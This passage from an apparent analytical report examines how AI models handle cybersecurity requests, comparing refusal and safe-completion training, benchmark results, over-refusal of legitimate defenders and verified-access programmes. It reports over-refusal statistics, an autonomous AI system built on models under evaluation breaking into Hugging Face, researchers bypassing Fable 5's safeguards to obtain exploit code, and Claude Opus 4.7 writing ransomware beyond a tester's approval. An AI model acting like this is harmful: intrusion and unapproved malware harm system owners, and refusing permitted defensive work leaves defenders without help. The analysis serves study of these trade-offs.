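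The evidence for level 1 is weaker. Both models failed to exploit the same nine of the 12 vulnerabilities at that level. Those nine may be hard to exploit, in which case the experiment cannot show how much a crash demonstration would help with an easier one.

### Safe completions compared with refusals

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and all the same other post-training data, but one learned to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. These two also differ in design, data and general ability, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the training method.

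The test used about 9,000 anonymised prompts on sensitive subjects, taken from real ChatGPT use. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model labelled the intent of each prompt, judged whether each answer broke the policy, and rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4. The table shows how the safe-completion model in each pair differed from the refusal-trained one.

| Intent of the prompt | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 against o3 | Helpfulness, GPT-5 against o3 |
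|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher | Much higher |

The controlled pair's most relevant results for security are on dual-use prompts, where the model trained on safe completions gave fewer unsafe answers than the other model, and its safe answers were slightly more helpful.

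The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks, because a model could gain a point or more on the rating scale by adding advice to its refusals, without getting better at deciding what to withhold. A bare refusal scores 1, general safety education scores 2, and useful alternatives score 3.

People who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the controlled safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%. They also judged 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%.

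Yuan and colleagues do not report separate results for cybersecurity. They group it with weapons and other crime in a category called "illicit", which makes up 67% of the prompts. In this category, the controlled safe-completion model was safer than the refusal model on dual-use prompts but slightly less safe on malicious ones. The researchers argue that its additional failures were probably less severe.

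The paper's detailed case study used 620 prompts related to biological risks, on which the controlled safe-completion model was as safe as the refusal model and about half a point more helpful. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Security may be a harder case, because a user can run code as soon as the model writes it, whereas a biological procedure still requires materials and laboratory skill.

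OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also credits safe completions with making GPT-5's faster, non-reasoning version safer than GPT-4o on illicit requests. As with the o3 comparison, the models differ in many other ways that could also explain the result.

These results do not show what SFT contributed, because safe-completion training changes both the SFT examples and the RL reward, and Yuan and colleagues do not report results for a model trained only on the examples. They say the method acts mainly in the RL stage. To separate the two effects, researchers could train one model with the new examples and the old reward, and another with the old examples and the new reward. There is no evidence yet that using the three kinds of example alone would produce the same benefits.

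### Partial answers to real security questions

*Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence about security. Yang and colleagues sent eight models 150 real questions from the website Security Stack Exchange. Three experts had classed 50 of these as ambiguous because the request was dual-use or did not make clear who had authorised the work. Yang and colleagues counted an answer as partial if it was useful but withheld the operational core, and counted a full answer with a warning as full. The table shows each model's responses to the 50 ambiguous questions.

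| Model | Refused | Partial answer | Full answer | Blocked by the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 21 | 25 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 16 | 33 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 0 | 12 | 38 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 8 | 9 | 33 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 3 | 47 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 3 | 47 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0 | 2 | 48 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9** | **76** | **301** | **14** |

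OpenAI's three models gave partial answers to 31% of the questions, and the other five models did so for 12%. Safe-completion training may explain the difference, but GLM-5 gave more partial answers than GPT-5.6 Sol, so other kinds of training evidently produce them too.

A high count of partial answers is not necessarily good, because a full answer may have been appropriate in some of those cases. Partial answers can also be unsafe. In biology, *RefusalBench* (2026) found that responses classed as partial compliance ranged from a complete procedure with a disclaimer to a harmless change of subject.

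OpenAI has continued to use the approach. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate" on difficult prompts, measured without the company's outer safeguards. The rate counts any response or action that the policy does not forbid. This would normally include a bare refusal, so a model could score well without giving any partial help. OpenAI measures unnecessary refusals separately.

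### One task with three intentions

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measures safety and helpfulness together. Its test has 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious request about the same underlying task. In a hypothetical set about password resets, a helpdesk manager might ask how to make resets harder to abuse, a second user how people get past the identity checks, and a third how to take over a former partner's account.

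The sets cover seven kinds of harm, including cyber compromise (breaking into, controlling or disrupting digital systems). GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and four computer science students reviewed the final collection. The task stays the same within a set, so a change in the model's response is more likely to reflect the user's apparent intention than the subject or difficulty of the request.

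Uppaal and colleagues tested 20 models, defining an answer's utility as its helpfulness multiplied by its safety. This is much like OpenAI's reward, except that safety can only be 0 or 1. GPT-5.4 had the highest mean utility, at 0.56, and the average across the models was 0.42. Even a perfect model would score below 1, since there is often little it can safely do for a malicious request. On the dual-use prompts alone, GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 and the average was 0.48.

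The test also measures the share of sets in which all three answers are safe. Suppose a model gives 60 unsafe answers to the 300 prompts in 100 sets, so its average safety is 80%. If the unsafe answers all come from the same 20 sets, the share of fully safe sets is also 80%, but if they come from 60 different sets, it is 40%.

Whole-set safety was consistently lower than average safety, and it varied more between models. For example, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was safe on more whole sets. This matters for a security assistant because an attacker whose malicious request fails can try a more ambiguous version.

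Rewording a prompt also sometimes changed whether the answer was safe. Uppaal and colleagues gave the models five versions of each dual-use prompt, all with the same meaning. On average, all five answers were safe for 53% of the prompts, all five were unsafe for 21%, and the rest got a mix of safe and unsafe answers.

The models were less consistently safe when asked to explain or troubleshoot than when asked for a plan or procedure. Requests for a procedure are often more obviously risky, while an explanation can reveal a weak point without looking like instructions. Defenders often need explanations and troubleshooting, so a security assistant would face many of these harder cases. Cyber compromise was not among the two safest or the two least safe subjects.

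### Why high-level answers were often unsafe

Uppaal and colleagues sorted the answers to dual-use prompts into four response modes. The table gives averages across the models.

| Response mode | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | About 2% | Not reported |
| High-level answer to the original request | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the request | 54% | 19% |
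| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

High-level answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones, although they left out the practical steps. Uppaal and colleagues explain that such an answer still serves the request's risky aim. It may describe how an attack works, which weak points to look for or which strategy is most effective, and a capable attacker can work out the remaining steps. An answer that reframes the task can include plenty of practical detail because it serves a different aim, such as protecting an account instead of taking it over.

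The percentages do not prove that changing the response mode would make an answer safer, because the models chose the mode. They may have given high-level answers to the most dangerous requests and direct answers to the mildest. A fairer experiment would have the same model answer each request in every mode.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the harm of each answer from 0 to 3. On dual-use prompts, its ratings averaged 0.71 lower than those of the human reviewers, so the true unsafe rates may be higher. However, the reviewers were students and checked answers from only one model.

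The results still raise a concern about OpenAI's SFT examples. Yuan and colleagues define the restricted answer as "high-level, non-operational" guidance, which resembles the mode that Uppaal and colleagues most often found unsafe. Yuan and colleagues' third kind of response, a refusal with constructive alternatives, is closer to reframing. Developers who write restricted answers should therefore decide what the user could safely accomplish and write a complete answer for that, instead of only removing the steps from a full answer.

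Uppaal and colleagues took the dual-use prompts that had produced unsafe answers and asked each model what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models often recommended an unrestricted answer, so they had failed to identify the risk. GPT-5.4 more often recommended a limited answer or a refusal, although it had originally given unsafe detail. Examples that teach a model to classify requests might help it identify the risk, but a model that already does so and still gives unsafe detail needs practice writing restricted answers that stay within the policy.

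### Explaining a newly patched vulnerability

The invented question about the file-transfer server shows the difference between a vague answer and a reframed one. The vendor has released a patch that many customers have not installed. An administrator needs to know how urgent the patch is, while an attacker wants to use the flaw before everyone updates.

A developer might write this high-level answer for the training data:

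> The flaw lets an outsider skip the login by tampering with session data. Attackers usually look for servers that are open to the internet and haven't been updated, then copy as many files as they can.

The answer contains no working exploit, but it tells an attacker which part of the software to examine and which servers to look for. The harm is probably small, since vendors often publish this much and an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software. The answer also gives the administrator almost nothing to do. With illustrative scores of 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety, its reward would be 0.27.

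A concrete answer about detection and patching would be more useful:

> This flaw can let someone in without a password, so install the update as soon as you can. Check your server's version against the vendor's notice. If you can't update today, block access from the internet. Then search the logs for administrator sessions with no matching login, accounts nobody recognises and unusually large downloads. If you find any, isolate the server and keep the logs for investigation.

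This answer scored 0.8 in the earlier example. It contains more practical detail than the vague summary but less information about how to attack. It answers a slightly different question from the one the user asked, so a student who wanted to understand the flaw might be disappointed.

Some details are unsafe to give even in an answer about detection. The answer recommends comparing version numbers because a test that sends the malicious input to the server would be a proof of concept. It also describes the traces of a break-in without quoting the request that causes one. If the user had said that the server belonged to a competitor and asked how to get in, OpenAI's policy would require the model to refuse to give even the vague summary.

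OpenAI set a similar limit when it released GPT-6 Astra. The widely available version helps with secure code review and patching but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### When a defender needs the missing detail

A security professional could object that the concrete answer leaves out details that specialists need. Someone who writes detection rules may need to know exactly what the malicious request looks like. The owner of a hospital device that cannot be patched may need to test whether a workaround stops the attack. The vendor's engineers have to check that the patch covers every route to the flaw, and general advice about logs will not help them do that.

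One reply is that most people who ask about a new patch do not need this detail. They need to find their affected machines, update them and check whether anyone has already broken in. OpenSafeIntent offers some support for this. When a model's answers to the benign and dual-use versions of a task were both safe, utility was only 0.04 lower on average for the dual-use version. Most of the lost utility on dual-use prompts came from unsafe answers, which score zero, rather than from safe answers that withheld too much. However, the 0.04 difference leaves out tasks where either answer was unsafe, and these may include the ones where the dangerous detail is essential. The ratings also came from a language model, not from defenders who had tried to use the answers.

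A model can also give more help when the user supplies more material. It can examine the owner's logs, review the patched code or suggest a harmless regression test like the one in the YAML example. For the hospital device, it could help the owner restrict which machines can connect to it. Some specialists would still need a proof of concept, and a policy could allow the least dangerous kinds of proof. On Saebo and colleagues' scale, a demonstration that only crashes a test copy of the server would be level 1, while one that lets the user log in without a password would be level 4.

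Commercial services do not yet make this distinction well. Saebo and colleagues tested seven closed-weight models. Five refused all 157 requests for proofs of concept at levels 1 and 2, as well as every riskier one. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the lower-risk requests and 13% of the higher-risk ones. Contrary to the scale's recommendations, Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the lower-risk requests (93%) than of the higher-risk ones (76%).

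The researchers also calculated a score by adding the rates of correct help and correct refusal and subtracting 1. A fixed rule that allowed all vulnerability analysis and refused every proof of concept and exploit would score 0.733. None of the ten models tested beat this rule, even though it ignores the differences between proofs of concept. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724.

Better examples of partial answers would not have changed these results much, because the providers' filters, or an automatic switch to another model, accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company deliberately made its safeguards more cautious. They block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity for GPT-5.6 Sol as for earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that they can inconvenience legitimate users.

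Removing the filters does not fully answer the objection either. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses some highly dual-use requests without the filters, such as penetration testing of live systems. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse such requests from trusted defenders less often.

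## Refusals met by real defenders, and access for verified users

Most tests of false refusal use prompts that researchers wrote or chose for the purpose. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, published in March 2026 by researchers at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies training data, examines requests that people made while defending computers under attack. Its 2,390 prompts come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. The organisers had sanctioned the work, so the researchers counted every refusal as false.

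Of the three 2024 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The table gives the combined results. The offensive terms are 11 words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell".

| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With an offensive term | 30.5% |
| Without one | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |
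| About system hardening | 43.8% |
| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| About incident response | 18.9% |
| About log analysis | 0% |

### How the researchers counted refusals

A program labelled responses as refusals by searching for certain phrases. These included plain refusals, such as "I can't help", but also "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". If a student asked about a suspicious file and the model examined it and called it "potentially malicious", the program would record a refusal. This may have inflated the refusal rate for malware analysis in particular.

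Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. The program had marked 50% of them as refusals. The researchers marked 35%, and they agreed with the program on 80% of the responses. These figures imply that 65 of the 100 responses the program marked were real refusals, and that it missed five among the other 100. The researchers conclude that their published rates are upper bounds.

That conclusion is doubtful, because the program marked only 12.2% of the whole dataset, so the sample must have contained far more marked responses than usual. If the researchers drew half of it from the marked responses and half from the rest, the corrected overall rate is

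0.65 × 12.2% + 0.05 × 87.8% ≈ 12.3%.

The two kinds of error would then nearly cancel, and the overall rate would be about right. They might not cancel within a single task, so the rates for hardening and malware analysis are much less certain.

### Whether vocabulary caused the refusals

The researchers describe the prompts with and without offensive terms as semantically equivalent, but they sorted the students' prompts only by whether any of the 11 words appeared and did not match them for meaning. Students who wrote "payload" were probably more likely to be asking for something risky, which could explain some of the difference. The published percentages also imply that only about 120 prompts contained one of the words.

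The researchers then trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models had refused. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random refused prompt above a random answered one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A classifier that used only offensive terms and statements of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used embeddings of the whole prompt scored 0.827. The researchers infer that the models were responding to similarity in meaning to harmful content, not just to keywords.

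The low score for keywords has a simpler explanation, which is that the words were rare. They appeared in about 12% of the refused prompts and 4% of the answered ones, so on their own they would give an AUC of only

0.5 + (0.12 − 0.04)/2 = 0.54.

A word could trigger refusals quite often and still predict few of them, because most refused prompts did not contain it.

The embedding result shows that refusals were concentrated among prompts with similar content. But embeddings reflect the requested action as well as the subject, so a model that correctly recognised risky requests would produce the same pattern. The findings are consistent with models learning to refuse from surface cues, but they do not prove it.

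### The effect of stating authorisation

Models refused more often when students mentioned that they had permission or belonged to a defending team. The researchers suggest that such a statement may mark the request as sensitive, or that models may have learned to associate it with attackers' false claims. Another possibility is that people mention permission mainly when they are asking for something alarming. The category is also broad, since it includes any prompt containing "competition" or "our network".

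To separate these explanations, the researchers used a language model to remove the statements while keeping the technical request. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the comparison between different prompts, but the test used only about 130 prompts, so the fall amounts to roughly 11 refusals.

The researchers also describe rewriting the prompts that models had refused. If they resubmitted only those, chance variation alone would turn some refusals into answers, and no answer could turn into a refusal. They would have needed to resubmit the refused prompts unchanged to measure the effect of chance, and they report no such test.

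In their published example, a student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. Anthropic now classes such credential attacks as high-risk dual use, so refusing was not clearly a mistake, even at a sanctioned contest.

The study's highest rate, 50%, was for prompts that contained both an offensive term and a statement of authorisation. The other published rates imply that there were only about ten such prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

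There is good reason for a model to give a claim of permission little weight, since the attackers known as GTG-1002 made the same claim, but less reason for it to treat an honest user worse for making one. The experiment suggests that the 2024 models treated honest users worse when they claimed permission, but confirming this would take a larger test with unchanged prompts as a control.

The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score but report no result, so the study does not show whether refusals hurt the teams' defence. The study's refusal rates also do not describe current models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tool, Claude Code, much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and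 refuses fewer harmless ones, but this result covers sensitive subjects in general.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts how the system turned out to be running on OpenAI models that were undergoing a security evaluation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the company's investigation.

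The investigators had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted to use language models to reconstruct what had happened. They first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. They then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. They finished the analysis in hours, though it would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

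Later accounts add details that Hugging Face did not give. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face names no provider, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) does not name the models either. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, writes that the switch delayed the response. That is plausible, but Hugging Face does not mention a delay. Hugging Face also states that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

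If Fable was one of the models, the block was an error by Anthropic's own standards, which list log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering among the benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers are not meant to stop. The material that investigators have to supply is one likely cause. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A harmless question about an attack log can therefore trigger a block because of the log's contents.

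Other defenders have reported similar trouble. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO in June 2026 that routine incident response and forensic work was automatically rerouted from Fable 5 to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic had said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but most sessions don't involve security, so a security analyst could encounter it far more often.

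A software engineer makes two complaints in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). The first is that Claude Code found a flaw in the engineer's own product that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. Anthropic classes fixing a known flaw as benign, so this was probably a false positive. The second is that Claude will not adapt public proofs of concept to test the same product. This is a complaint about the policy, since Anthropic deliberately blocks exploit development for unverified users.

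### Blocks that look like refusals

Users often describe all these events as the model refusing, but the decision can come from several places.

| Source of the decision | What the user may see | What the developer would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | An answer that declines in the model's own words | The model's training |
| A separate classifier | An error message, or a notice that another model answered | The classifier or its threshold |
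| A monitor for unauthorised actions by the model | A paused or ended task | The monitor |

An external block can easily be mistaken for a refusal by the model itself. In April 2026 a security tester asked Claude Code to look for patterns in some new settings of Git, a tool that records changes to code. The reply said Claude Code was unable to respond and mentioned "restrictions on violative cyber content". According to *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), it arrived as an API error with a link for requesting an exemption, which points to an external block. Developers who use Claude Opus 5 through the API may get only a code for why the response stopped, unless they have set up a fallback model.

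Some of these blocks fall within the safety margin that Anthropic deliberately builds into its classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and users experience it as the model refusing reasonable requests.

Better SFT examples could prevent refusals by the model itself, but not those by external safeguards. The competition study mostly counted phrases in the models' answers, so its findings are relevant to training, at least for older models. The complaints from 2026 are mostly about external safeguards, which also produced almost all the closed-model refusals that Saebo and colleagues recorded.

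### Why confirming a flaw can require an exploit

Security researchers object most strongly to refusals to help with proofs of concept. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, argues that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) explains that an apparent vulnerability may be unreachable in practice, may depend on a rare configuration, or may not let an attacker do what the developers fear. A controlled attack can settle these doubts, show how urgent the repair is, and later confirm that the repair works.

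This is a good argument for allowing some demonstrations, but they do not always need to be complete exploits. A policy could let all users request the harmless crashes at the bottom of Saebo and colleagues' scale and reserve the more powerful demonstrations for verified testers.

A single exploit demonstration contributed to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026. Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards, and it had identified several vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

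Anthropic reports that every other model it tested, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It described the work as routine defence. Even so, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and accepted that the classifier would flag ordinary coding and debugging more often. Anthropic had an interest in playing the incident down, but if its comparison is right, blocking this demonstration kept little from attackers and made work harder for legitimate users.

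### The case for restriction

Attackers have used commercial models to do serious harm. SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026) summarises a case from Anthropic's August 2025 threat report, in which one person used Claude Code against 17 organisations over about three months. The attacker stole bank details and medical records, then used the model to write ransom demands, some for more than $500,000. Anthropic stopped the attacker only after much of the damage had been done.

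Critics reply that attackers can use unrestricted models instead. Bianco writes that state-sponsored groups moved to models on their own machines after losing access to commercial ones, and that downloadable models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. But the attacker in the 2025 case chose a commercial model even though others were available, which suggests the commercial model offered some advantage. A provider can also watch for misuse of its own service and close accounts, as Anthropic eventually did.

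The case for restriction is strongest when a model can do something that freely available models cannot. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack on the computer running it. OpenAI therefore strengthened the model's trained refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the time on adversarial prompts designed to obtain forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expected its safeguards to hinder defenders more at launch than it ultimately wants.

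Verification is meant to reduce this friction by lowering the share of attackers among the people who receive help.

### Who qualifies for wider access

OpenAI launched its programme as Trusted Access for Cyber, and the June 2026 version of its help page still used that name. The programme is now called Daybreak Trusted Access and has two tiers. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. The table summarises both companies' current published rules.

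| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individual adults, companies and governments | Code review, malware analysis, incident response and checking patches |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Businesses | Authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis and confirming vulnerabilities |
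| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |

OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended work and ability to strengthen security more widely. Anthropic asks individuals for government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for their registration details.

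The requirements for Red Team Access are much stricter. A company's own testing team must supply evidence of its security programme and experience, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Among other conditions, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers, which excludes a skilled tester who has just started a business.

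Anthropic also considers an organisation's legal environment and customers. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It works with the US government to review every applicant for Specialized Access.

### What approval unlocks

The GPT-6 Astra system card shows how much OpenAI's safeguards affect legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of two models completed with standard safeguards and with Daybreak Blue.

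| Task and model | Standard safeguards | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept creation, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
| Proof-of-concept creation, GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences, GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences, GPT-6 Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, both models also completed all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests. OpenAI regards this as evidence that restrictions still apply outside the tier's intended scope.

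These results overstate what many Blue users can now get from Astra. OpenAI now applies standard safeguards to Astra for Blue users unless their workspace also has approval for Daybreak Red. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra always requires Red, and individuals cannot apply for Red. A freelance tester with Blue approval can still get fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol and some GPT-6 models. Businesses with Red approval can use GPT-5.6-Cyber but need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

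Approved users still need the owner's permission to test a system. OpenAI also forbids customers from passing their access on to others, while Anthropic requires separate approval for work for clients. In every tier, Anthropic forbids denial-of-service attacks, extortion, election interference, physical damage, and the mass destruction of data or devices.

Both companies warn that some blocks may persist after approval. Specialists told InternetUA that, even after verification, the same request could get a full answer one day and a shortened answer or a refusal another day. Under the earlier version of its programme, which had a single level of access, Anthropic approved the tester whose question about Git settings had been blocked. The approval came within days and covered dual-use work but not ransomware, yet Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote ransomware for the tester.

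### Delays, identity checks and open models

Verification takes time that a defender may not have during an attack. Anthropic aims to review applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed the Red Team reviews. After approval, an administrator often still has to turn the access on. At Hugging Face, the intruder spread through several internal systems over a weekend, so teams need to apply before an emergency.

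In the techtipsy post, an engineer objects to supplying a passport and letting Anthropic retain data in order to protect a product they already control. Anthropic requires data retention to look for misuse. Organisations already exempt for Claude Fable or Mythos can keep zero data retention for internal work in the programme, contrary to the post's claim that applicants give up any existing exemption. Individuals and smaller companies are less likely to have an exemption.

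Some defenders choose open models instead. The engineer used GLM 5.3 to prove the flaw existed, fix it and check the repair. Chris Thompson, who leads the security company RemoteThreat, argues in the InternetUA report that the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese models they can use without approval.

Refusals are only one reason for the shift. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense, which develops exploits, says his colleagues use local models for this work to keep the material under their control. An undisclosed vulnerability can be worth millions of dollars, and a leak could let criminals use it before a patch exists. Such a company might prefer a local model even if commercial ones never refused. These accounts come from people with strong views or commercial interests, and they do not show how many defenders have switched.

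Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback ready. Tracking refusals would also give providers better evidence than complaints do, if the teams recorded whether the model or a separate safeguard stopped each request.

### What developers disclose about security training

The GPT-6 Astra system card describes some of OpenAI's security training. Since GPT-5.5, OpenAI has added simulated tasks in which the model has to act safely as well as answer safely. It builds the newer tasks from records of real use involving cybersecurity, and considers them much more realistic than its earlier synthetic tasks. It also trains the model on adversarial prompts designed to defeat its refusals.

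OpenAI also trained Astra to apply a stricter refusal boundary, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. With this setting, the model refuses most dual-use requests that it would normally answer. It can therefore refuse one user a request that it would answer for another, without a separate classifier. This gives OpenAI some of the flexibility of an adjustable threshold, which ordinary refusal training lacks.

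The card's description of this training omits the number of security examples and the share that are refusals. It also does not separate what the model learned through SFT from what it learned through RL. Outsiders therefore cannot use it to work out which examples produced Astra's behaviour.

Anthropic has published more about its classifiers than about its training examples. Its two posts on Fable 5's safeguards list safety training as one layer of protection but do not describe the training data. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic says the safeguards are designed to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as before, but to let the model look for vulnerabilities in source code.
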